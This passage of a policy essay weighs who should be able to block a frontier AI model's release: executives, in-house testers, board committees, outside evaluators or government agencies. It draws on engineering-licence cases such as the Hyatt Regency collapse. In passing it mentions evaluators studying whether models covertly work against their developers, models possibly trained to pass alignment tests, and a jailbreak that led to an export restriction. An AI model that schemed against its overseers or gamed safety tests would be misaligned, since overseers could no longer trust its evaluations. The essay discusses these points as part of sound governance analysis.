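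This could easily happen at OpenAI, where executives appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group and its chair. The company could reduce the risk by letting its directors or an outside body choose the veto holder and decide whether to keep them. The holder would then be an employee who doesn't answer to the executives, and the arrangement would have much in common with a veto held by the board or an outside body.

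## The case for leaving the decision with executives

A tester can show that a model answers dangerous requests, but whether to release it also depends on how many people it would help, what the law requires, how well the company can protect it and what competitors already offer. Supporters of executive authority argue that someone has to weigh all of these factors together, and that technical staff see only some of them. They would let staff advise as forcefully as they like, but leave the final decision to the chief executive.

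### Weighing safety against other considerations

A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. A security engineer can measure how many flaws it finds, but deciding on a release also requires estimating how quickly hospitals and banks would repair their systems and whether attackers could already get a similar model elsewhere. The engineer may know no more about either question than the chief executive does.

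Technical staff also specialize in different dangers. OpenAI tracks risks from biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research, each of which requires different specialists. The company cannot fully study nuclear risks because that work requires classified information. A biologist with a veto could block a model without knowing how much it would help people defend their computers.

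Releasing a model also involves choosing who may use it. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record partly by pointing out that it had turned away firms under Chinese control. A tester has no special knowledge of foreign policy or of how much revenue the company can afford to give up.

A veto limited to safety would leave most release decisions with executives. They would still choose the customers, the price and the release date, and they could hold back a model the testers had approved. The testers would answer a narrower question, such as whether the classifiers stop a particular dangerous request.

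Deciding whether a model is safe enough is partly a value judgement. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and no test can determine how much is sufficient. Executives could set the standard in advance, such as no more than one dangerous answer in 10,000 attempts, and let testers judge only whether the model meets it. That would work for familiar dangers, but when a danger is one nobody foresaw, someone still has to decide how much risk to accept, and testers aren't obviously better at that than executives.

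### One person to hold responsible

If the chief executive makes the decision, everyone knows whom to blame for a bad one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took this position in a September 2025 interview about the rules for how ChatGPT behaves. "The person I think you should hold accountable for those calls is me," he said, adding that he or the board could overrule such decisions (transcript by The Singju Post, 2025). The same reasoning applies to releases, though Altman was not discussing them.

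Economic theory gives some support for leaving the decision with executives. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, show that when several bosses share the gains from checking a subordinate's work, each has less reason to check it. Sharing can still help if checking soon becomes very hard for one person, as may be true of a chief executive with hundreds of pages of test results. They also cite a legal argument that a boss who could have intervened should bear responsibility when the subordinate could not pay for the damage, as no tester could after a large cyberattack.

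Responsibility matters less if nothing happens to the person who accepts it. In October 2026 Amodei answered a list of criticisms from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One concerned a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Anthropic later walked the letter back. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this and two other matters better, and took responsibility for them. Such an admission is useful, but by itself it has little consequence for an executive.

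A chief executive can also be hard to remove. Fortune (2024) reported that when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, large numbers of staff threatened to leave, and he returned with a mostly new board.

If a release also required a tester's signature, executives might use it to deflect blame, saying after an accident that the experts had approved the model. But the signature need not reduce the chief executive's responsibility, since both the executive and the tester could be held accountable for the release.

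### Objections that are not about safety

A tester might use a veto for reasons other than safety. For example, a tester who opposes the company's military contracts could block the model that the military plans to use. Every model has flaws, so the tester could cite a real defect, and colleagues may struggle to prove that it was not the true reason. A team could also hold up a launch to get more staff or computers. The mass threat to leave OpenAI shows that employees will use their collective power in a fight over who leads the company.

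The company could guard against misuse of the veto by accepting only written objections that cite a specific safety rule and include evidence. Other testers could then repeat any test used as evidence. This would not reveal anyone's motives, but it would make a weak objection easier to reject.

Executives can have mixed motives too. Amodei listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards and support for a California safety law, and acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz thought other considerations had forced several of these decisions, but did not think any were schemes. Outsiders would find it hard to separate safety motives from self-interest, whoever made the release decision.

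### Two candidates for the same post

Executives might give a veto to someone more agreeable than the expert they would accept as an adviser, a concern raised in the reply to Akash's proposal. The strength of this argument against a veto depends on how often executives follow advice.

Suppose a company expects to build 10 unsafe models and is choosing between two candidates to review them. One, an independent expert, would notice 8 and object to all 8. The other, who is more agreeable, would notice 6 but feel able to object to only 3.

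| | Independent expert without a veto | Agreeable candidate with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models noticed | 8 | 6 |
| Objections made | 8 | 3 |
| Releases stopped if executives accept half of the advice | 4 | 3 |
| Releases stopped if executives accept a quarter of the advice | 2 | 3 |

The expert stops more unsafe releases than a timid veto-holder only if executives accept more than three in eight objections. So the selection argument is strongest at a company whose executives already listen to their staff, and weakest where supporters of a veto are most worried.

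Executives can choose agreeable advisers as easily as agreeable veto holders, and at OpenAI they already appoint the Safety Advisory Group. If the same agreeable candidate would get the post either way, giving that person a veto is an improvement, because three objections would stop three releases rather than the one or two that advice would stop. The company could also give the veto to the expert who already holds the advisory post, so the executives' choice of veto holder would have no effect until the next appointment.

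Selection affects executives too. Directors and investors choose and reward them, and may prefer a chief executive who launches quickly if the company needs money. The selection argument is a reason to be careful about who appoints a veto-holder, but it doesn't show that the chief executive will have better judgement.

### Whose judgement executives follow

Even without a veto, testers may in practice decide some releases. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to the person whose judgement the organisation actually follows. A boss who has no time to study the evidence will often do best to approve whatever a well-informed subordinate recommends, which gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority.

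In one mathematical model, a boss and a subordinate both try to learn what each option would lead to. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss learns the answer, the boss decides. If only the subordinate learns it, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, the boss follows the subordinate.

Suppose that, across 100 launches, the chief executive works out the risks in 20 and the testers independently do so in 90. In 72 launches, only the testers know the risks, so their judgement prevails. Both know the risks in another 18, and who has the right to decide matters only in those. If they agree on 12 of the 18, a veto could change 6 of the 100 launches.

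How people see those 6 launches depends on how much they trust executives. Some would say the chief executive has understood the testers' finding and has good reasons to launch anyway. Supporters of a veto would reply that in these cases the chief executive is giving in to commercial pressure.

The testers' influence in the other 72 launches is also less secure than it looks. Aghion and Tirole expect a boss to follow a better-informed subordinate only if their aims are similar enough. Their basic model has just one subordinate making recommendations, while at an AI company both the testers and the launch team make them. Aghion and Tirole also show that a boss investigates less when a decision is urgent. Two days before a launch, a busy chief executive may well approve a recommendation without investigating it, and that recommendation could come from the launch team rather than the testers.

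The right to decide is of little use without information. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said Altman had made the board's job very difficult by withholding information, according to Fortune. Executives also depend on testers for information. According to Aghion and Tirole, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the boss's may keep quiet because a better-informed boss is more likely to overrule them. A tester with an early suspicion might therefore wait until the evidence is overwhelming, so that the launch team has less time to argue against it. A tester with a veto could raise the suspicion sooner at less risk. But where the two sides trust each other, keeping the decision with the boss can encourage communication.

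A veto could also give testers more reason to investigate. In the model, a subordinate's gain from extra effort is proportional to 1 − *E* if the boss decides and 1 − *βE* if the subordinate decides. Here *E* is the probability that the boss learns the answer, and *β* is the share of the benefit that the subordinate can still expect when the boss's preferred option goes ahead. If *E* is 80% and *β* is one half, these values are 0.2 if the boss decides and 0.6 if the subordinate does. But the boss checks less when the subordinate decides, because the answer is less useful to the boss. A veto gives staff only part of the decision, so both effects would probably be smaller at an AI company.

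Aghion and Tirole's theory does not clearly favour either side. They expect bosses to keep the decisions that matter most to them and to hand over decisions that are too new for them to have built up expertise. The release of an advanced AI model fits both descriptions. Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise in which the boss can overrule the subordinate, but doing so is hard enough that the boss does it only when the stakes are high. An override that the chief executive has to sign and explain could work in much the same way.

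### If one company stops and others continue

In February 2026, Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause. It argued that a careful company that stopped alone would let careless developers set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. Semafor quoted an Anthropic board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase comes from the story of Odysseus, who was saved by being tied to the mast because it kept him from acting on a decision he would have regretted.

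A staff veto would restrict the company in a similar way. Testers might block a release without knowing that a rival was about to launch a similar model with weaker safeguards. Executives are more likely to know about the rival's plans and could take them into account.

Amodei also believes that a leading company can improve the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the company in front, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

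*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Many employees accept that such small leads make it hard for one company to slow down alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies said that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

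Blocking a release does not stop a company's research, because its engineers can keep training models and using them internally while they fix the flaw. The company loses sales and perhaps customers, which could hurt its research if the delay is long. But two weeks spent repairing classifiers is short compared with a lead of several months. Anthropic chose to delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

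Every company can also make the argument from competition. If five developers each release an unsafe model because the other four will, the public gets five unsafe models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that a company racing for the lead makes others race too, and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes that an example set from second place would have some effect, but a weaker one than an example set from the lead.

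GovAI worried that without the promise to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, though it came to see the new policy as a whole more positively. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the company had replaced firm barriers with arguments that only Anthropic itself had to find reasonable. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, but its executives would have to reach that conclusion while competitors kept going.

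Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. That is much longer than the US lead over China, so Lifland concludes that it probably requires international coordination (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Neither a tester's veto at one company nor a careful chief executive could provide that coordination.

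## The case for placing the veto with a board or an outside body

A company that gives its testers a veto still pays them, promotes them and can dismiss them. People who hold the third view agree that someone should be able to stop a release, but want it to be someone whose career does not depend on the company's executives. The main candidates are a committee of the board, an outside evaluator working under contract, and a government agency.

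Supporters of a board or outside veto distrust executives for similar reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the AI industry should police itself at all. He pointed out that when Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even OpenAI says, in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, that no single lab should decide the pace of AI. Khan (2026) examines that blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

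### A committee of the board

Unlike testers, a board can dismiss a chief executive who ignores its veto. A board's power can also be harder to remove than a right that exists only in company policy. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has agreed to notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

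The main objection is that directors work part-time and mostly see the evidence that management selects. In the two-day example, a presentation to the directors might include one line about the flaw, and they would need some experience of model testing to know what to ask.

Paul Christiano has that experience. In his statement on joining the committee, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three years, while stressing that these were subjective estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly, and he said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

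Some readers doubted that one expert director would change much. One asked whether Christiano had any reason to believe the committee would be a meaningful check in practice, and another warned that a company can ignore its own governance rules. A third thought that by joining, Christiano had in effect agreed not to speak frankly about what AI companies were doing. Another reader disagreed and found the statement starker than Christiano's earlier public writing.

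The nonprofit might also be able to employ its own safety researchers, separate from the company's staff, which could solve much of the information problem. A few researchers who answered only to the committee could repeat the tester's experiment and report the results to the directors without going through the executives who wanted to launch. But they would need access to the company's models, and the committee would have to insist on it.

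Christiano wrote that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. A board committee cannot make such verification possible by itself, because most of what it sees is confidential.

### An outside evaluator with a contract

Outside evaluators test models professionally, so they can understand the evidence better than most directors, and they do not depend on the company they are testing for promotion. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same.

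Amodei gave the evaluators three jobs: checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of models and their training process. These jobs do not include stopping a release. The comparison with banking therefore overstates the evaluators' power, since a bank supervisor has legal authority.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. It gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that much of the company's safety evidence is too sensitive to publish, so the company wants outsiders to examine it and share their conclusions. METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can remove confidential information from them.

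OpenAI signed agreements with its four outside assessors on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

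In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Goodfire, another of the four, is producing findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work. These agreements determine what the assessors can study and publish, but don't give them a veto.

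METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on July 15 and the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It published the review on November 5, almost four months after July 15. An evaluator with a veto would have had to decide much sooner, although METR might not have blocked models whose overall risk it considered low.

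Readers also had limited means of checking METR's reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

The main objection to relying on a contract is that the company can end it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, and that METR's staff know this. Gyges also thinks METR is too small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and not independent enough. METR does not take cash from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of their models for research and has disclosed that some staff have close social ties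 to the companies' employees.

Gyges notes that Anthropic could have signed a legal agreement giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Such a contract might bar the company from releasing a model without the auditor's approval, and from dismissing the auditor while a decision is pending. That would protect the auditor during a dispute, but the contract would eventually expire, and an auditor hoping for a renewal would have some of the same worries as an in-house tester hoping for a promotion.

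The contract would also have to say what counts as a good reason to refuse. This is fairly easy for the classifier flaw, because anyone can resend the dangerous requests and count how many the model answers. It is much harder for loss of control. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. An evaluator who refused a release over loss of control would rely on judgement, and the company could argue that its own experts' judgement was just as good.

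### A government agency

A company cannot dismiss a government agency, and an agency can apply the same rules to every developer. Shared rules also partly answer the argument from competition, since a careful company would not have to stop while its American rivals carried on.

US government testing is voluntary, however. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine their models before release, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies can turn down voluntary reviews, as Anthropic did when it declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

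Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the United States should require the most powerful AI models to be vetted before they reach the public, as it does with cars, medicines and nuclear technology. A model that failed would stay off the market. Any decision to block a model would be time-limited and as reversible as possible, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access before the public.

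The memo also describes what can happen without such a process. On June 12, 2026, the government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5, which effectively suspended access to it worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe. Sexton says the government responded very differently to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities, and asks whether the administration's poor relationship with Anthropic contributed to the difference.

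The government can already stop a model, but the company cannot know in advance what would lead it to do so. Formal rules would make the decisions more predictable, although Sexton accepts that giving an agency authority over releases could let a future White House block models for reasons unrelated to safety. An agency might also be too slow. Companies release new models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration, for example, can take years to act.

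Sexton's alternative is for the government to license private auditors, known as independent verification organisations. They might work faster and be harder for politicians to control. But the companies would pay them, which could lead them to approve models without proper scrutiny. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have these auditors report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it.

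OpenAI's blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before the most capable models are released, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would still make the decision, and would have to publish the findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan objects that an evaluator in this position cannot really block a release. Suppose CAISI can finish four evaluations before the deadline and companies submit six models. Companies could release two models without a completed evaluation, along with any of the other four that CAISI had warned against. The rule would therefore offer the least protection when CAISI had the most models to evaluate. Khan suggests a limited extension when the agency runs out of time, instead of automatic permission. The blueprint avoids giving one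 government office the power to censor releases, which Khan considers a legitimate aim, but publishing a warning or suing the company afterwards would not undo a catastrophe.

The agency would therefore need money as much as legal authority. CAISI's budget is $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. Khan thinks the hardest part would be hiring experts whom AI companies can pay far more. Many of the best candidates would come from those companies, so the agency would also need rules on conflicts of interest.

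Anthropic has asked for a stronger government role than OpenAI has. Khan describes Anthropic's June 2026 proposal as a testing regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (which delegates some findings to aircraft makers' employees), with the government able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Developers would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. According to The Decoder, a rating and assignment system would keep developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

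Congress has not passed any of this. Amodei renewed his call for legislation on November 30, now also asking for embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal bills have largely stalled under the Republicans, but Democrats could push one through after they take control of Congress in January, even if the White House is unenthusiastic.

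### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires them to publish frameworks, but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

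Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit might reveal that a company had ignored its testers, but probably months after the launch.

The European Commission has had a more direct power since August 2, 2026, when it became able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The Next Web reported that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission kept a model off the European market, the company could still release it elsewhere or use it internally.

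None of these duties and powers requires a company to name someone on its staff who can refuse a release, but the state laws allow it. If a company wrote a tester's veto into the safety framework it has to publish, regulators and the public would know about the promise, and executives who ignored the veto could face legal questions as well as an internal complaint.

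## Whether professional engineers' stamps prevent failures

American states require a licensed professional engineer to stamp the design of a bridge, a dam or a large building. The stamp is a seal and signature by which the engineer takes personal legal responsibility for the design. An engineer who thinks the design is unsafe can withhold the stamp, and the local building department will not accept the plans without one. The engineer therefore holds something close to a binding veto, and a public authority enforces it.

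### What a stamp commits an engineer to

State boards license engineers under broadly similar rules. To qualify, an engineer must earn an accredited four-year degree, do four years of increasingly demanding work under a licensed engineer, and pass two exams, according to *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents.

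The engineer must also be in "responsible charge" of the work, which means personally making the engineering decisions or supervising the people who do. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals applied a law that made it a misdemeanour for engineers to seal plans that neither they nor people under their immediate supervision had prepared. A tester at an AI company, by contrast, examines a model that other people have built. The nearest equivalent to a stamping engineer would be whoever leads the model's development.

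A client whose engineer refuses to stamp the work can look for another. Likewise, if any qualified employee may sign a launch form, a company can look for another signer, and the sign-off can amount to no more than consultation. But a replacement engineer has to take charge of the work and risk their own licence, so someone willing to sign is harder to find than inside a company.

The licence also changes what the engineer stands to lose. A state board can stop an engineer from practising by suspending or revoking the licence. An employer can dismiss an engineer who refuses to stamp a design but cannot take away the licence, so the engineer can work elsewhere. A tester at an AI company may damage their career by blocking a launch, but no licensing board can discipline them for approving a bad model.

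Wyoming passed the first state licensing law for engineers in 1907. Texas passed its own in 1937, months after a gas explosion at a school in New London killed about 300 people, most of them children. By 1950 every state and territory had such a law, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers.

### The industrial exemption

Many engineers never need a licence, because state laws exempt much of the work that companies do for themselves. A manufacturer's employees can usually design its products without a stamp. Some people regard this industrial exemption as a concession that supporters of licensing made to overcome industry's resistance to the original laws. Aircraft design falls under a separate system, in which the regulator delegates some approvals to the manufacturer's own staff.

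The NTSB counted 34 states that exempted public utilities from needing a professional engineer's stamp in 2019. It called the exemption a loophole in many cases, because an exempt company may not have to use an engineer at all. ENR reported that Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, contrasted the exemption with haircutting, which requires a licence in every state.

Engineering societies disagree about the exemption. In its position statement *Licensure Exemptions*, the NSPE calls for states to abolish it and license everyone in responsible charge of work that could affect public safety. A sector of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers supported keeping it (ASME, 2014), and the chemical engineers' institute endorsed its statement. They said they would reconsider if most state boards made it easier for an engineer licensed in one state to practise in another. They also wanted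 any change to protect the jobs of experienced engineers who had never needed a licence.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On July 17, 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. Jack Gillum, a licensed engineer, had put his seal on the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, who was also licensed, ran the project under Gillum's supervision.

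The original design hung both walkways from the roof on the same six steel rods. Each walkway rested on its own connections to the rods, so the connections under the fourth-floor walkway supported only that walkway. The steel fabricator found this awkward to make and proposed two sets of rods. One set would run from the roof to the fourth-floor walkway, and the other would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one. This doubled the load on the fourth-floor connections, which then had to support both walkways.

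Duncan approved the change without the calculations needed to establish whether it was safe. National Bureau of Standards investigators found that the walkways could carry little more than their own weight from the day they were built. The original connections, shown on the sealed drawings, also fell short of the city's building code.

The engineers had several chances to find the error. A technician at their firm asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one set to two, and Duncan replied that the new arrangement was basically the same. An architect also asked whether the arrangement was safe, and Duncan said it was. When part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction, the owner paid the firm an extra fee to check the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel, but the firm checked only the roof steel and then reported that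 the walkways were satisfactory.

The technician was in much the same position as a tester who can only advise. He raised the right question with a licensed engineer, who had the authority to stop the change but didn't. A veto could have saved the walkways only if someone other than Duncan or Gillum had held it. Neither engineer objected, so the case also provides no evidence on whether a client would have respected a refusal.

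It does show that the seal made it easy to establish who was responsible. The engineers argued that custom allowed them to rely on the fabricator to design such connections. The Missouri Court of Appeals rejected this, partly because the law exempted the fabricator's staff from licensing, so a board could discipline only the project's engineers. Gillum's seal made him answerable for Duncan's mistakes as well as his own. The state board revoked both men's licences and their firm's certificate, and the court upheld the decision.

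The court also held that the board could have disciplined the engineers even if the walkways had never fallen, since the offence was neglecting their duty. The standard was gross negligence, which the hearing commission defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". A careful engineer who made an honest mistake would not meet that definition. A similar standard at an AI company might ease the worry that testers who have to sign off on releases will block safe models to protect themselves.

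The penalties came slowly, however. The board filed its complaint in 1984, more than two years after the collapse, and the appeal lasted until 1988. AI companies, by contrast, replace their models within months.

One collapse also doesn't show how many other collapses stamps have prevented. When an engineer refuses to stamp a weak design and the client strengthens it, there is no accident to investigate.

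### The Merrimack Valley gas explosions

On September 13, 2018, gas at far too high a pressure entered homes in three Massachusetts towns north of Boston. The fires and explosions killed one person, sent 22 to the hospital and damaged 131 buildings. No professional engineer had stamped Columbia Gas's plans for the work that caused them, because Massachusetts exempted utilities from the stamp requirement.

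The company was replacing an old cast-iron gas main with a plastic one. Regulators kept the gas pressure in the neighbourhood low, measuring it through small pipes called sensing lines that were attached to the old main. When a crew disconnected that main, the pressure inside it fell, and the regulators opened fully, as they would if the whole neighbourhood were short of gas. The crew had followed its instructions, which did not include moving the sensing lines to the new main first.

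The field engineer who prepared the plans had about a year's experience when he received the project and was not yet eligible to take the licensing exam. He prepared the plans without looking at drawings of the sensing lines. The department that maintained the regulators did not review the project, because company rules let the engineer decide whether its review was needed.

Two months later, the NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review (Urgent)* (2018) concluded that a review by every department, together with a licensed engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission. This is the strongest official support for stamps in either case, but it doesn't separate the effect of the seal from that of the wider review. The department that maintained the regulators might have caught the error without a stamp.

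The final report gives further reason for doubt, because two of the managers who signed off on the project already held engineering licences. Both told investigators that they had not examined each step of the plans, and one said he reviewed routine work only at a high level. Supporters of stamps can reply that neither manager was in responsible charge, so neither had to check the details or answer for them as a licensed engineer. That is a fair reply, but Gillum had both duties at the Hyatt and still sealed a drawing he had not reviewed.

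A stamping engineer would also have had to find out about the sensing lines. The company kept that information in several places, including paper files and technicians' vans. A construction supervisor knew that the lines had to be moved and mentioned it in a 2016 email, but he signed all three reviews of a project that left that step out. The NTSB claimed less for stamps in its 2019 report than it had the year before. It found that a stamp would show that a qualified professional had approved the plans, and it named weak engineering management as the probable cause.

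The NTSB also recommended equipment that a single mistake could not disable. It had investigated a nearly identical accident in El Paso in 1977, and six others since 1969 in which high-pressure gas entered low-pressure systems. A pressure-limiting device at each home would protect the people inside even if the planner, the reviewer and the stamping engineer all missed the same step.

Massachusetts changed its law within weeks. *An Act Further Providing for the Safety of the Commonwealth's Natural Gas*, which the governor signed on December 31, 2018, requires a professional engineer's stamp on gas plans that could pose a material risk to public safety. The gas company keeps the plans, and the state's Department of Public Utilities can audit them. The audit may come after the gas is flowing, whereas a building department sees a stamp before construction starts. The NTSB urged the states that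 still had the exemption to remove it for gas projects.

The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Order Adopting Final Regulations* (2021) then set the detailed rules. The engineer must understand the particular company's gas system as well as gas engineering in general, and cannot stamp generic plans. In an emergency, a company can act first and get the stamp afterwards, but a loss of business or profits does not count as an emergency. An AI company could limit overrides of its testers in the same way, so that a promised launch date would not justify one.

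Gas companies told the department that few engineers knew their systems well enough. The state's society of professional engineers pointed to more than 15,000 licence holders, but the companies doubted that many of them had that knowledge. The department declined to take the shortage into account, and the companies said they had met the requirements so far. The Northeast Gas Association, a trade group, argued that several layers of protection are often safer than relying on one credentialed engineer. The department agreed that such layers were important but wanted the stamp as well.

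### Evidence on licensing and quality

Two accidents are not enough to establish how often stamps prevent failures. That would require comparing failure rates for similar projects with and without stamps, and there appears to be no such study for engineers.

The closest work measures how licensing affects engineers' pay, so it cannot show whether licensing makes their designs safer. *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) combined census survey data on engineers with their states' licensing laws. It found that licensing had a small and often statistically insignificant effect on wages and hours, and suggested that regulation of engineers was too diffuse to have a larger one. This is mildly reassuring about cost, since a rule that made engineers scarce should have raised their pay.

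Across occupations in general, the costs of licensing look larger. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2019) compared occupations that some states license and others do not. Licensing raised wages and hours but reduced employment. After allowing for the possibility that licensed workers are better, the paper estimated that licensing eliminates, on average, 12% of the total benefit that workers and consumers get from an occupation (its surplus).

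That estimate is weak evidence about stamps because it compares states, and every state licenses engineers for work such as bridges. It also covers only workers and consumers, while a bad design can kill people who are neither, such as the guests in the Hyatt lobby, who had not hired the engineer.

A direct study of failures would be difficult because they are rare. The NTSB report covers eight accidents of this type, including Merrimack Valley, in about 50 years across 50 states, or roughly one per state every 300 years. Massachusetts could therefore go decades without another, whether or not its new rule helps. States also tend to extend licensing just after a disaster, as Texas and Massachusetts did, when a quieter period is likely even without a new rule. A simple before-and-after comparison would make the stamp look more effective than it is.

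Smaller errors would be easier to count. A gas company could record how many mistakes its stamping engineers correct before work begins and how many a second reviewer then finds in the stamped plans. The NSPE concedes that a licence "doesn't guarantee safety or eliminate risks".

### The licence that software engineers did not want

NCEES, the national council that runs engineering licensing exams, first offered one for software engineers in 2013. The NSPE, two groups from the electrical and computer engineers' institute IEEE, and the Texas licensing board developed it, according to the NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). When the council announced in 2018 that it would end the exam, 81 candidates had taken it over five sittings. Only 19 people had registered for the April 2018 sitting, and the council scheduled the last one for April 2019.

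One obstacle was the general examination candidates had to pass first. According to IEEE-USA InSight, many competent software engineers had not studied the broader engineering it covers. A more basic problem was that most had little use for the licence, because companies could sell software without anyone's stamp. An engineer who passed gained a credential but no power to stop a product. The low turnout is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if the law required a stamp.

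### Proposals to license AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor, wants to require a licence for engineers who build commercial AI products. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, blames much of the harm that AI causes on engineers who either do not know how to build better systems or are told not to. Under the proposal, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), engineers would also develop technical standards for each field and police their own profession. An article in Lawfare adds university requirements, codes of conduct from independent organisations, and the suspension or loss of a licence for breaking them.

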